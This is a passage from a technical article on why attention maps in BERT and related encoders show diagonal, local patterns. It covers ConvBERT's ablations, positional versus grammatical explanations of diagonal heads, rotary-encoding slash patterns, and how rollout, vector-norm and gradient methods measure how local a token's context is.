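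ConvBERT has half as many attention heads as the model it modifies, six per layer instead of 12 in the base size. Each layer joins the heads' outputs to the output of the convolution. Jiang and colleagues pretrained this new architecture rather than finding the diagonal heads in a trained BERT and swapping them out. "Replacing" local heads therefore means only that the new model has fewer heads and a local operation beside them.

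### What the ablations support

The paper separates the effect of removing heads from that of adding the convolution. The scores are averages over eight GLUE tasks.

| Model size | All heads | Half the heads | Half the heads plus span-based convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.4 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Medium-small | 82.0 | 80.9 | 82.1 |
| Base | 85.1 | 84.9 | 85.7 |

In the small and base models, removing half the heads made almost no difference, and the convolution then added 0.8 points. At the medium-small size, removing heads lowered the score by 1.1 points, and the convolution made up for the loss. The last medium-small model also has a slimmer feed-forward network, which made little difference by itself. The gain at this size doesn't seem to come simply from extra parameters, since widening the model to the same 17 million parameters gave only 81.1.

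The small model's score depended on the type of convolution. Conventional convolution, which applies a fixed rule to neighbouring tokens, lowered the score to 78.2, below the score with no convolution. Dynamic convolution scored 80.6, no better than removing half the heads, and the span-based version scored 81.4.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the window on the small model. The score was 79.6 for a window of one token, 80.4 for three, 81.1 for five and 81.2 for 17. They chose nine, which scored highest. A window of three covers the current token and its two immediate neighbours, which correspond to a narrow diagonal in the attention map, and it brought no gain over the original model. The convolution's benefit seems to depend on a wider stretch of text. But these differences are small, and the paper reports a score of 85.7 in one table and 86.0 in another for what appears to be the same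 base model.

The headline result is much larger. On the GLUE test sets, the base model scored 86.4 after longer training, 5.5 points above BERT-base. Most of that gain probably comes from a different pretraining task. ConvBERT learned by replaced token detection, the method of an earlier model called ELECTRA. A small helper model fills masked positions with plausible words, and the main model judges, for every token, whether it is original or replaced. Jiang and colleagues report results for both tasks on the small models, with the same training text:

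| Architecture | Masked words, as in BERT | Replaced token detection |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 75.1 | 79.7 |
| ConvBERT-small | 75.9 | 80.6 |

Changing the task added about 4.6 points, while changing the architecture added less than one. The gain from changing the architecture was consistent across both tasks, and the new architecture used slightly less computation.

These results support ConvBERT as a design, but they are weak evidence about the heads in the original BERT. If half the heads can be removed without replacement, then good performance after replacing them with a convolution doesn't show what they did. They could have computed local dependencies, duplicated other heads, or contributed very little. The rest of the network also trained with the convolution in place, so it could have learned a different way of doing the same tasks.

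d'Ascoli and colleagues ran an experiment that makes this last point vivid. They changed the attention layers in the first ten of DeiT's 12 blocks so that each head started out attending at a fixed distance, as in a convolution. Then they froze those layers and trained the rest. The model reached 78.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, compared with 79.1% for an ordinary DeiT of the same kind. With a random starting point instead of a convolutional one, the frozen model reached only 73.7%. So local structure was useful, but a model could nearly match ordinary attention without learning any attention patterns in those ten layers. Nobody would infer from this that DeiT's original heads were all fixed convolutions. When the researchers let the modified layers train, the heads moved away from their local starting point, and in layers 6 to 10 they practically ignored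 position. In the first five layers, some heads continued to use position while the average over heads declined.

There is one measurement in ConvBERT that speaks more directly to a division of labour. Jiang and colleagues define diagonal concentration as the weight within four tokens of the attending token, divided by the weight further away:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{|i-j| \le 4} M_{ij}}{\sum_{|i-j| > 4} M_{ij}}$$

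On MRPC, $C$ was 0.941 for BERT and 0.608 for ConvBERT's attention heads, which means that roughly 48% and 38% of the attention weight was local. We would expect this drop if the convolution had taken over some of the local dependencies. But ConvBERT also has fewer heads, and there is no figure for the natural comparison, a model with half the heads and no convolution. The absolute values are also hard to interpret because $C$ depends on length. A uniform attention map gives 0.67 on 20 tokens and 0.21 on 50.

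### Attention heads that perform a convolution

Jiang and colleagues call convolution more suitable than attention for local dependencies, though Cordonnier and colleagues proved that attention can also perform convolution. Their theorem is about images, but they note that it extends to sequences such as text, where the construction is simpler.

Give each head $h$ its own target distance $\Delta_h$, for example $-1$ for the previous token. Then let its score for a token at distance $\delta = j - i$ depend only on position:

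$$s_{ij} = -\alpha(\delta - \Delta_h)^2$$

The score is highest at the target distance, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly it falls off. With $\alpha = 5$, the tokens on either side of the target each get $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of the target's weight, so the target takes almost 99% of the row. As $\alpha$ grows, the share approaches 100%. Head $h$ then passes on $x_{i+\Delta_h}W^{(h)}$, and the layer adds these up:

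$$\sum_h x_{i+\Delta_h} W^{(h)}$$

This is a convolution, with one head for each position in the window. Two numbers per distance, $\delta$ and $\delta^2$, give the heads enough positional information to do it, because multiplying out the square gives $-\alpha\delta^2 + 2\alpha\Delta_h\delta$ plus a constant that cancels in the softmax.

$K$ heads can cover a window of $K$ tokens in text, while a $K \times K$ window in an image takes $K^2$ heads. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) extends the proof to models that work on patches and shows that its constructions use the smallest possible number of heads. Twelve heads of BERT's size could in principle cover 12 positions. But BERT adds a vector for each absolute position to its input, while the proof assumes that heads receive relative distances directly. Cordonnier and colleagues also say that they didn't test text models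 and can't claim that such models learn to convolve.

A more general version of their proof requires only that the heads' attention rows span the required positions, so that some weighted combination of the rows picks out each position. No head has to attend to a single position. Suppose one head gives 0.7 to the previous token and 0.3 to the next, and another does the reverse. Then 1.75 times the first row minus 0.75 times the second leaves exactly the previous token. The value and output matrices can supply those factors, including the negative one. The layer can therefore process the previous token alone, although neither head attends to it alone and their averaged map is split evenly between the two neighbours.

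Cordonnier and colleagues trained six-layer models with nine heads per layer to classify small images. When attention could use only position, some heads in the first layers learned to attend to individual pixels, much as in the proof. When attention could also use content, some heads in layers 2 and 3 still did so. This is good evidence that attention can come to act like convolution without being forced to, at least in images, where neighbouring pixels are usually related.

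### Encoders with local windows

More recent encoders usually keep attention but limit its reach in some layers. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, which mixes global and local attention layers. In a test with up to 100 billion training tokens, this mix had identical downstream performance to global attention in every layer and was much faster.

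This comparison is cleaner than ConvBERT's headline result because it changes only the reach of attention, but it concerns a much larger scale. ModernBERT's window of 64 tokens on each side covers all of a 20-token sentence. Even in *Deneb-Vritra*, where ModernBERT's inputs average 101 tokens, the local layers cover most of the text. The result suggests that most layers can do without distant context, but not that they need only adjacent words. The evidence is less settled for long documents. ModernBERT did worse than a rival encoder in one retrieval test without long-document fine-tuning, and Warner and colleagues list local attention among the possible reasons.

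Other encoders use similar layouts with different windows. *BMFM-DNA* (2025) adopts ModernBERT's layout for DNA sequences. In *NeoMME* (2026), every sixth layer and the last one are global, and the rest alternate between windows of 256 and 1,024 tokens on each side. *BioBigBird* (2026), an encoder for biomedical text, combines a sliding window with a few global tokens and random connections. Outside encoders, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a large language model that mixes 128-token windows with global layers.

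Averaged maps from such models need particular care because the window itself creates a band. ModernBERT-large, for example, has 10 global and 18 local layers. If every head spread its weight evenly over all the tokens it can reach in a 1,000-token input, cells inside the window would be about 15 times as bright as cells outside it in the average over all layers, even though no head prefers near tokens to far ones within its reach.

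## Does a diagonal come from word position or from grammar?

In English, grammatically related words are often adjacent. In "the dog ran", "the" depends on "dog", and "dog" depends on "ran" as its subject. On this sentence, a head that always attends to the next word would produce the same diagonal map as a head that attends from each word to the one it depends on. Their maps differ only on sentences like "the hungry dog ran", where a next-word head would attend from "the" to "hungry" and a grammatical head from "the" to "dog".

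Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link verbs to their subjects or nouns to pronouns. The candidates they found were heads with diagonal maps. Related words in English are often neighbours, so the researchers could not tell these links from ordinary attention to the previous or next token.

Pande and colleagues measured the overlap between grammatical and local heads. They scored grammatical heads the same way as local ones, but counted the weight on a word's subject, object, adjective or adverb. On average over four tasks, 71% of the heads that qualified as grammatical also qualified as local, with a range of 42% to 89%. Much of this overlap follows from the definitions. If a head gives half its weight to the previous token in a 40-token input, and that token is the grammatically related one 40% of the time, the related word gets an average weight of at least 0.2. That is eight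 times an even share, and the threshold is three times, so the head would count as grammatical without using any grammar.

One way to avoid the problem is to leave neighbouring words out of the test. Kovaleva and colleagues did this with FrameNet, a database of sentences in which annotators have marked the participants in a situation, such as the buyer, the seller and the goods for the verb "sell". They kept sentences of at most 12 tokens and dropped those where the linked words were less than two tokens apart, which left 473 sentences. For each of the 144 heads in pretrained BERT, they took the largest weight between linked tokens in each sentence and averaged it over the sentences. Two heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both gave a high weight to "he" when updating "agitated".

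Kovaleva and colleagues call this limited evidence, which seems right. Even a head that spread its weight evenly over such a short sentence would give each token about 0.07, and taking the largest of several weights raises the average. Both heads exceed the 99th percentile of all heads, but if that percentile is taken over the 144 averages, one or two heads will always exceed it. The test also kept words two tokens apart and did not control for position, so a head that always attends two tokens back could score well. Disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any GLUE task.

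### Comparing heads with a fixed offset

Clark and colleagues built a control for position into their test. They used Wall Street Journal sentences annotated with the word that each word depends on. For example, a determiner or adjective depends on its noun, and a subject or object depends on its verb. For each word, the head's prediction was the other word with the largest attention weight, ignoring [CLS] and [SEP]. They tested every head in both directions, from the dependent word to the word it depends on and the reverse.

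The baseline ignores what the words are and always picks the word at a fixed offset from the dependent. With an offset of +1, it always picks the next word to the right. Clark and colleagues chose the best offset for each relation, so the baseline shows the highest accuracy that a single fixed distance can reach on that relation.

| Relation | Best head (% correct) | Fixed offset (% correct) | Gain |
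|---|---|---|---|
| Noun compound ("stock" → "market") | 70.4 | 70.2 (+1) | 0.2 |
| Preposition | 66.7 | 61.8 (−1) | 4.9 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 (+1) | 7.3 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 (+1) | 13.0 |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 (−2) | 41.7 |
| Passive auxiliary ("was" → "sold") | 82.5 | 40.5 (+1) | 42.0 |
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 (+1) | 42.6 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 (−2) | 46.8 |

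For noun compounds, a gain of 0.2 points is no evidence of grammar, especially since the head was the best of 144, each tested in two directions. The gain for prepositions is also modest. But no single offset can explain the result for direct objects, because the best head finds the verb in 87% of cases and the verb stands exactly two words before its object in only 40%.

A near-tie with the baseline doesn't prove that a head is positional, though. Head 10 in layer 4 is the best head for noun compounds, adjectives and passive auxiliaries, and the best offset for all three is +1. If this head only attended to the next word, it would match the baseline on each relation. But it scores twice the baseline on passive auxiliaries. The near-tie on noun compounds shows only that the head and a next-word rule are right about equally often there.

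Beating the baseline rules out a fixed offset but doesn't establish that a head represents grammar. For many determiners, a rule such as "attend to the nearest noun on the right" would find the noun they belong to. That rule uses the type of word as well as its position, so it falls between the two explanations.

Clark and colleagues also tested coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing, as when "she" refers back to "the president". These links are usually too long to appear as a diagonal. One head in layer 5 picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for always choosing the nearest mention and 52% for choosing the nearest one with the same main word. So at least some heads in BERT attend by content, although we can learn little from this head about the ones with diagonal maps.

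In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) found a similar division in BERT-large. They ignored the direction of each link and used a different set of annotated sentences.

| Relation | Best head (% correct) | Fixed offset (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adjective | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Adverb | 62.6 | 57.6 |

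A copy of the model with random weights scored below 17% on all four relations, so the heads' accuracy comes from training. Without the baseline, the 84% score for adjectives would look almost as impressive as the result for objects.

Neither study found a head that parses whole sentences. Across all relations, the best head in Clark's test was right 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word. Htut and colleagues built complete sentence trees from individual heads' attention weights. These trees were only slightly better than a chain linking each word to its neighbour, even though the method was given the correct root of each tree and the chain was not. They conclude that some BERT heads specialise in particular relations but that none works as a general parser.

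### How position alone can make a diagonal

The attention scores in BERT's first layer show how a head could produce a diagonal without using the words at all. Let $x_i$ be the word vector at position $i$ (with the segment vector included) and $p_i$ the position embedding. Leaving out layer normalization, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = (x_i + p_i)\,B\,(x_j + p_j)^T, \qquad B = \frac{W_Q W_K^T}{\sqrt{d}}$$

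where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{x_i B x_j^T}_{\text{word–word}} + \underbrace{x_i B p_j^T}_{\text{word–position}} + \underbrace{p_i B x_j^T}_{\text{position–word}} + \underbrace{p_i B p_j^T}_{\text{position–position}}$$

The last term contains no words. Suppose it equals 6 when $j$ is the previous position and 0 everywhere else, while the other three terms together stay between −1 and 1. In a 20-token input, the worst case for the previous token is a score of 5 against 19 competitors with a score of 1 each. Its weight is then

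$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 19e^1} \approx 0.74$$

The previous token gets at least 74% of the weight in every sentence, whatever the words are, and more than 99% in the best case. A grammatical head would need a large word–word term, for example one that is high whenever $x_i$ is a determiner and $x_j$ is a noun. It would still need some information about position to choose between two nouns.

Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, plotted all four terms for a pretrained BERT on a batch of sentences. The two mixed terms looked almost uniform, so words had little preference for particular positions. The paper also introduces a variant called TUPE, which drops the mixed terms and computes the position–position term with its own matrices. Among models with separate matrices for words and positions, dropping the mixed terms did not lower the average GLUE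 score, which was 83.6 with them and 83.8 without.

Because TUPE keeps positions and words apart, Ke and colleagues could plot the position–position term by itself. Of the 12 heads, some favoured the previous positions, some favoured the next positions, some attended locally, and others attended more widely. Training produced these patterns from random starting values, so training on masked words can produce a purely positional diagonal. But TUPE is a different model and reuses the same position terms in every layer, so this result doesn't show how much BERT's own diagonal heads depend on position.

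In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, Wang and Chen (2020) found that BERT's embedding for each position resembles those of nearby positions, with no clear pattern further away. When they used linear regression to recover the position number from the embedding, the estimates for BERT were off by an average of 34 places out of 512, compared with one place for GPT-2. When they tried to predict which of two positions came first, they were wrong in 20% of cases for BERT and under 2% for GPT-2.

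Wang and Chen infer that BERT's embeddings capture mainly local position. They suggest this is because a model that sees both sides of a masked word can usually guess it from the words nearby. The size of BERT's errors is hard to interpret, since the regression had 768 inputs and only about 410 training examples, but GPT-2's embeddings did well under the same conditions.

If nearby positions have similar embeddings, a head could easily attend from each word to its neighbours. This similarity alone would give a band centred on the main diagonal, because position 7 resembles position 8 exactly as much as 8 resembles 7. To attend to only one side, a head needs query and key matrices that treat the two directions differently.

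The four terms separate cleanly only in the first layer, before the vectors start to mix. Only one of the nine strongly local heads that Clark and colleagues found is in that layer. Later heads could still use the position embeddings, but the expansion can't show how much they do.

### Tests that separate the two explanations

Changing the text, or the language, can reveal what a local head responds to.

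| Change | Head that uses only position | Head that uses only grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the words with random ones | The diagonal stays | The diagonal breaks up |
| Insert "hungry" between "the" and "dog" | "The" now attends to "hungry" | "The" still attends to "dog" |
| Use a language where subjects stand further from their verbs | It misses most subjects | It still finds them |
| Swap two neighbouring words | The map stays the same | The map changes |

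**Other languages.** Kovaleva and colleagues suggested studying languages with free word order or with the verb at the end. *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) did so with multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The study used 1,000 sentences and their translations, so the content was the same in all 18 languages.

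Their result for subjects is the clearest evidence against a purely positional account. In English, the subject often stands just before the verb, and the best fixed offset finds 39% of subjects. In Hindi, the object and its modifiers often come between the subject and the verb, and the best fixed offset finds only 10%. One head in layer 3 finds 60% of subjects in English and 52% in Hindi. If it worked by a fixed distance, it could find at most 10% in Hindi.

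Results for whole sentences are less tidy. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, also tested multilingual BERT, but they averaged up to four heads for each relation and scored relations separately. The two studies agree on some languages and not on others:

| Language | Trees: linking neighbours | Trees: best head | Relations: fixed offset | Relations: up to four heads |
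|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36 | 47 | 52.8 | 73.2 |
| Czech | 40 | 53 | 44.3 | 69.7 |
| Finnish | 42 | 48 | 55.6 | 77.0 |
| French | 40 | 41 | 50.6 | 72.8 |
| Japanese | 43 | 45 | 56.9 | 69.5 |
| Korean | 55 | 64 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

All figures are percentages of correct links. The tree scores on the left are from Ravishankar and colleagues, and the relation scores on the right are from Limisiewicz and colleagues. French heads barely beat the baseline on trees but beat it by 22 points on relations, while Korean shows the opposite, so neither column alone is enough to conclude that attention in a given language is positional. Czech does well on both measures. In Russian, where every order of subject, verb and object is acceptable, the best head beats the tree baseline by 9 points, close to the 11 points in English. That is hard to explain if grammatical results in English are only a by-product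 of rigid word order.

Limisiewicz and colleagues adjusted the grammatical annotation to suit BERT's patterns, which raised some of their scores. In English BERT, for instance, accuracy on subjects rose from 70% to 76%.

In real sentences, other words sometimes separate two related words. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that different heads in English BERT cover the same relation at different distances. One head in layer 3 links an adjective to its noun when they are at most two positions apart. Another, in layer 7, links them when they are further apart, like "stable" and "economy" in "a stable, green economy". The researchers saw a similar split for objects.

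The head picks out the noun at varying distances but stops after two positions, and neither word position nor grammar alone explains that combination well. The researchers illustrate this pattern with example sentences and don't count how often it holds. For relations within a clause in English, a fixed offset found 52.8% of the links, the best single head found 67.8%, and a combination of up to four heads found 74.1%.

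In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined versions of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and a longer training schedule, that other researchers had trained on sentences with the words in random order. For each token in 100 sentences, they recorded the distance to the token with the largest attention weight. The model trained on shuffled text tended to favour adjacent tokens even in the first layer, while a model trained without position embeddings had a more uniform pattern.

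Shuffling breaks most of the grammatical links between neighbouring words, so training evidently doesn't need them to produce local attention. But the words were shuffled before the tokenizer split them into pieces, so the pieces of a rare word stayed together and in order. Some original word pairs also survived by chance, especially in short sentences. In small models that the researchers trained themselves, shuffling the pieces as well changed the attention patterns in the early layers. Some diagonals may therefore come from joining up the pieces of words, rather than from grammatical relations between words or a general tendency to attend to the neighbouring position.

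In *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021) changed the word order of English, Swedish and Russian sentences they fed to a trained multilingual BERT. They extracted trees from its attention maps and checked how many links were still correct. Reordering words inside a phrase ("He did not go school to yesterday") or moving whole clauses made little difference. Shuffling all the words did much more damage, lowering the share of correct links by 33 percentage points in one example.

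Both explanations predict this. After a small change, most words still have the same neighbours, so a positional head would produce nearly the same tree. A full shuffle removes the grammar along with the neighbours.

In the same study, replacing the position embeddings with zeros or random numbers changed the results only slightly. Taktasheva and colleagues conclude that the model barely uses position to build trees, which would count against the positional account. But their measure is the difference between the scores for the original and the reordered sentence. Without position embeddings, BERT should give both versions the same attention between words, so the difference should be near zero whether the trees are good or bad. To learn what the embeddings contribute, one would have to compare the scores on the original sentences with and without them.

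*Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (2021) compared BERT's attention weights before and after swapping two adjacent words in a way that broke up a phrase, and found that the amount of change depended on the layer. A purely positional head would give the same weights to the same slots after the swap, so any change must come from the words. But the change doesn't have to reflect grammar, since a head that responds to particular words would also react.

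Position and grammar are also not fully separate, because English uses position to express grammar. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) tested whether a simple classifier could tell subjects from objects using BERT's vectors. The difficult cases were nouns in unusual roles, where the words suggest the wrong answer. When the researchers scrambled sentences, moving no word more than two places, the classifier did no better than chance on these cases. BERT evidently needs exact local order to represent who did what to whom. A head that passes on the previous word regardless of grammar could supply part of that information, and later layers could use it to work out grammatical roles.

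### Rotary encoding and slash patterns

Many current language models, including the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead of adding position embeddings to the input. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly from one token to the next and others very slowly. When the model multiplies a query by a key, only the difference between their rotation angles matters, so the score depends on the tokens' content and the distance between them.

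Cheng and colleagues investigated what produces the slash patterns, or fixed-distance diagonals, that they had found in three such models. With RoPE, a head's score can be written as a sum of waves:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{d/2} a_l \cos\big(\theta_l(i-j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

Here $\theta_l$ is the angle by which pair $l$ turns per token. The sizes $a_l$ and starting angles $\varphi_l$ normally depend on the query and the key, and therefore on the words. But Cheng and colleagues found that in the slash heads, the queries before rotation were nearly the same for every token, and so were the keys. In each of the three models, the queries, the keys or both had on average more than 90% of their strength along a single direction. The values of $a_l$ and $\varphi_l$ are then almost constant, so the score depends almost entirely on the distance $i-j$. These near-constant values play the same role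 as a large position–position term in BERT.

The fast-turning pairs matter most for picking out one neighbour. If a pair turns by 1 radian per token and its starting angle puts its peak at the previous token, its contribution falls from 1 to $\cos(1) \approx 0.54$ one step further back. The contribution of a pair that turns by 0.01 radians falls only to 0.99995, which is too small a drop to distinguish neighbours. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that slash patterns depend on the fast and medium pairs. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same division between pairs that complete several turns within the context, which can combine into bands beside the main diagonal, and slow pairs, which help to create the bright columns at attention sinks.

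Different words get very similar queries and keys for reasons that vary by model. In the first layer of Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, the vectors of all tokens share a strong common component, and the slash heads' matrices extract it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the heads add a large fixed vector to every query and key, which outweighs the differences between words.

Cheng and colleagues also ran the random-word test. They fed the models 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each, drawn at random from the vocabulary, so that neighbouring tokens had no grammatical relation. The slash patterns remained, and the average weight on the diagonal was generally at least as high as on real text. For most heads it was more than half as high. Position therefore explains the diagonal in these heads. But Cheng and colleagues picked them for their strong diagonals, and a head with a fainter diagonal might depend more on the words.

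The random-word test shows how a trained head finds its target, but not why training produced such a head. Training might favour attention to neighbouring words because they are so often grammatically related. Cheng and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on regression problems, with no language in the input. They proved that gradient descent produces slash heads if the token vectors share a common component and the rotation speeds meet a certain condition, so a diagonal can develop without grammar. The proof doesn't extend to BERT, which adds learned position embeddings instead of rotating its queries and keys, but the random-word test would work just as well on BERT's local heads.

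## How local is the context that reaches a word's representation?

Suppose a head in layer 7 gives 90% of its weight to the previous position. Its map shows a clean diagonal, but six layers have already mixed information from other tokens into the hidden embedding at that position. The head may be picking up the neighbouring word, or something that an earlier layer moved there from the far end of the sentence. Even if every head in every layer attended only to the previous token, information could travel 12 tokens by the last layer.

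To find out how local a word's context is, researchers have to trace information from the input up through all the layers. They have done this by multiplying attention weights, comparing vector lengths or computing gradients. The results differ considerably, partly because each method defines a token's "contribution" differently.

### Multiplying attention weights

Attention rollout needs nothing except the attention maps. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's map over its heads to get $\bar{A}^{l}$. They then mix it half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection, and multiply the results layer by layer:

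$$\hat{A}^{l} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{l} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R^{l} = \hat{A}^{l}\,\hat{A}^{l-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $R^l$ estimates how much of input token $j$ is in position $i$ after layer $l$. It adds up the contributions of every path that information could take from token $j$ to position $i$.

If the invented map for "[CLS] the dog ran [SEP]" from the first section is the average map in both of the first two layers, information from "the" can reach "ran" along five paths, one through each token's position after layer 1.

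| Position after layer 1 | Share of "the" in that position | Share that "ran" takes from it in layer 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| the | 0.560 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| dog | 0.295 | 0.305 | 0.090 |
| ran | 0.035 | 0.545 | 0.019 |
| [SEP] | 0.020 | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| **Total** | | | **0.132** |

"The" makes up 3.5% of the representation of "ran" after one layer and 13% after two. The attention map shows hardly any direct attention from "ran" to "the", but about two thirds of the 13% arrives through "dog".

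Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer encoder trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced the input tokens one at a time with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. The gain was much smaller on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on film reviews. For that model, Abnar and Zuidema used gradients for the comparison, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

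### The share that the residual connection carries

Rollout assumes that the heads and the residual connection contribute equally. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated that, under this assumption, other positions would supply an average of 48.6% of each new vector in BERT-base. When they instead compared the lengths of the actual vectors, they got the 19% reported in the first section.

The difference matters because it compounds over 12 layers. Imagine a model in which every head attends only to the previous token, so that all 144 maps show the same perfect diagonal. If shares simply multiply from layer to layer, as rollout supposes, the final vector at a position would have this make-up:

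| Source of the information | Heads supply 50% per layer | Heads supply 19% per layer |
|---|---|---|
| The token itself | 0.02% | 8% |
| 1 token back | 0.3% | 22% |
| 2 tokens back | 2% | 29% |
| 3 tokens back | 5% | 23% |
| 4 tokens back | 12% | 12% |
| 5 or more tokens back | 81% | 6% |

The maps are identical in both columns, but most of the context comes from at least five tokens away in the first column, while nearly all of it comes from within four tokens in the second.

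Kobayashi and colleagues attributed the low share of other positions to the small vectors that the heads add. The heads' value and output matrices together shrink a typical vector to about 0.88 of its length, and heads often put their largest weights on tokens whose transformed vectors are short. The residual connection passes the old vector on at full length. Including the residual connection in the calculation cut the average share of other positions from 85% to 22%, and including layer normalization lowered that share to 19%.

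Earlier layers mix in more context than later ones, and larger models mix in less per layer, with 15% in BERT-large compared with 37% in the two-layer BERT-tiny. In the middle and deep layers, [MASK] tokens take 19–30% from other positions, compared with 15–20% for tokens overall. This makes sense because BERT has to guess a masked word from its surroundings.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, showed how much rollout depends on this share. They fine-tuned BERT-base on film reviews and compared each method's ranking of the input tokens with a ranking based on gradients. Standard rollout had a correlation of −0.24. Replacing the fixed half with measured shares raised it to 0.19. Also using vector lengths instead of attention weights and including both of the layer's normalization steps raised it to 0.77. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another,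 the three correlations were −0.05, 0.27 and 0.78.

### Tracing hidden embeddings back with gradients

Rollout and vector lengths both leave out most of what the feed-forward networks do. A gradient covers every calculation between the input and a hidden embedding. Brunner and colleagues used gradients in a method they call Hidden Token Attribution, which works as follows:

1. Choose a hidden embedding $e_j^l$, the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$.
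2. For an input token $i$, compute the gradient of $e_j^l$ with respect to that token's input vector $x_i$. It shows how strongly each number in the hidden embedding would respond to a tiny change in each number of the input vector.
3. Reduce the gradient to one number, its L2 norm, which measures its overall size.
4. Do this for all input tokens and divide each result by the total.

In one formula:

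$$c_{i,j}^{l} = \frac{\left\lVert \partial e_j^{l} / \partial x_i \right\rVert_2}{\sum_{k}\left\lVert \partial e_j^{l} / \partial x_k \right\rVert_2}$$

The contributions to a hidden embedding are never negative and sum to 1. Suppose each vector were a single number and the third token's hidden embedding were $0.6x_3 + 0.3x_2 - 0.3x_1$. The gradients would have sizes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, so $x_3$, $x_2$ and $x_1$ would contribute 50%, 25% and 25%, and the minus sign on $x_1$ would be lost.

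Brunner and colleagues applied the method to pretrained BERT-base on 408 sentence pairs from MRPC, the paraphrase task, with 26 to 92 tokens each.

| After layer | Median contribution of a token to its own embedding | Tokens whose embedding owes more to another token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Measured this way, about nine tenths of a typical embedding comes from context by the last layer. The token itself contributes the other 10.7%, compared with just under 2% if all tokens in an input of this length contributed equally, and it is still the largest single contributor in 70% of cases. From about layer 4, nouns, verbs and adjectives keep more of their own contribution than determiners and prepositions do. Using vector lengths, Kobayashi and colleagues found something similar in BERT-base, where frequent words took in more context than rare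 ones, but this pattern was absent or reversed in smaller BERT models.

The 30.6% after layer 1 seems to conflict with Kobayashi and colleagues' figures. By their measure, a layer keeps about 81% of the old vector on average, and even the most heavily mixed token in any layer kept 39%. Much of the gap could come from how the two methods add up many weak influences in different directions. For example, a token's own part of the new vector might have length 0.8, while each of 54 other tokens adds a part of length 0.03, all at right angles to one another. Kobayashi and colleagues first add the 54 parts into one vector, which has a length of only 0.22, so the context's share is 22%. Hidden Token Attribution adds the sizes separately, which gives 1.62, so the context's share is 67%. Its gradient also includes the effect that changing a word has on the attention weights, whereas the vector-length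 method keeps those weights fixed.

### How near the context is

Brunner and colleagues also sorted the contributions by distance. In the first, middle and last layers, the closest neighbours contributed the most. The nearest tokens had their strongest influence in the early layers, while tokens more than ten positions away had theirs in the deep layers. The researchers saw the same trend on MNLI and on CoLA, a set of mostly short sentences that tests grammatical acceptability. They conclude that the context in BERT's hidden embeddings is mostly local. ConvBERT's designers relied on this finding, although it describes the output of whole layers, not individual heads.

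Nearby tokens each contribute more to a word's embedding than distant ones do, but the data don't show that they contribute more in total. There are many more distant tokens, so together they could contribute most of the embedding. In a 55-token input, for example, a token might supply 11% of its own embedding, the five nearest tokens on each side 3% each, and the other 44 tokens about 1.3% each. In that case, 59% of the embedding would come from more than five tokens away. Brunner and colleagues plot how contributions fall with distance but give no total for any fixed distance.

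They also describe the plotted curve as a total over all tokens. If they did not correct for the number of pairs, the curve is steeper than it should be, because a 55-token input has 54 pairs of adjacent tokens and only 25 pairs that are 30 apart. The correction would matter little for the nearest few tokens, so the peak there is probably real.

Individual words can differ a lot from the average. In one sentence pair, the first sentence is about a pie business that doesn't fit a company's long-term growth strategy. The embedding of "fit" in that sentence drew on its neighbours in the first layers. Towards the last layers it drew on its object, "strategy", and on "fit" in the second sentence. The embedding of "long" drew mainly on "term" and little on the hyphen between them.

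[CLS] is the clearest exception. Most of its context comes from around the first [SEP], about 30 tokens away, and the two tokens on either side of that [SEP] contribute the most. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to the part of pretraining that used [CLS] to compare the two passages. Classifiers built on BERT usually use the [CLS] vector, so their input has context that isn't local.

### Why a mixed vector can still identify its word

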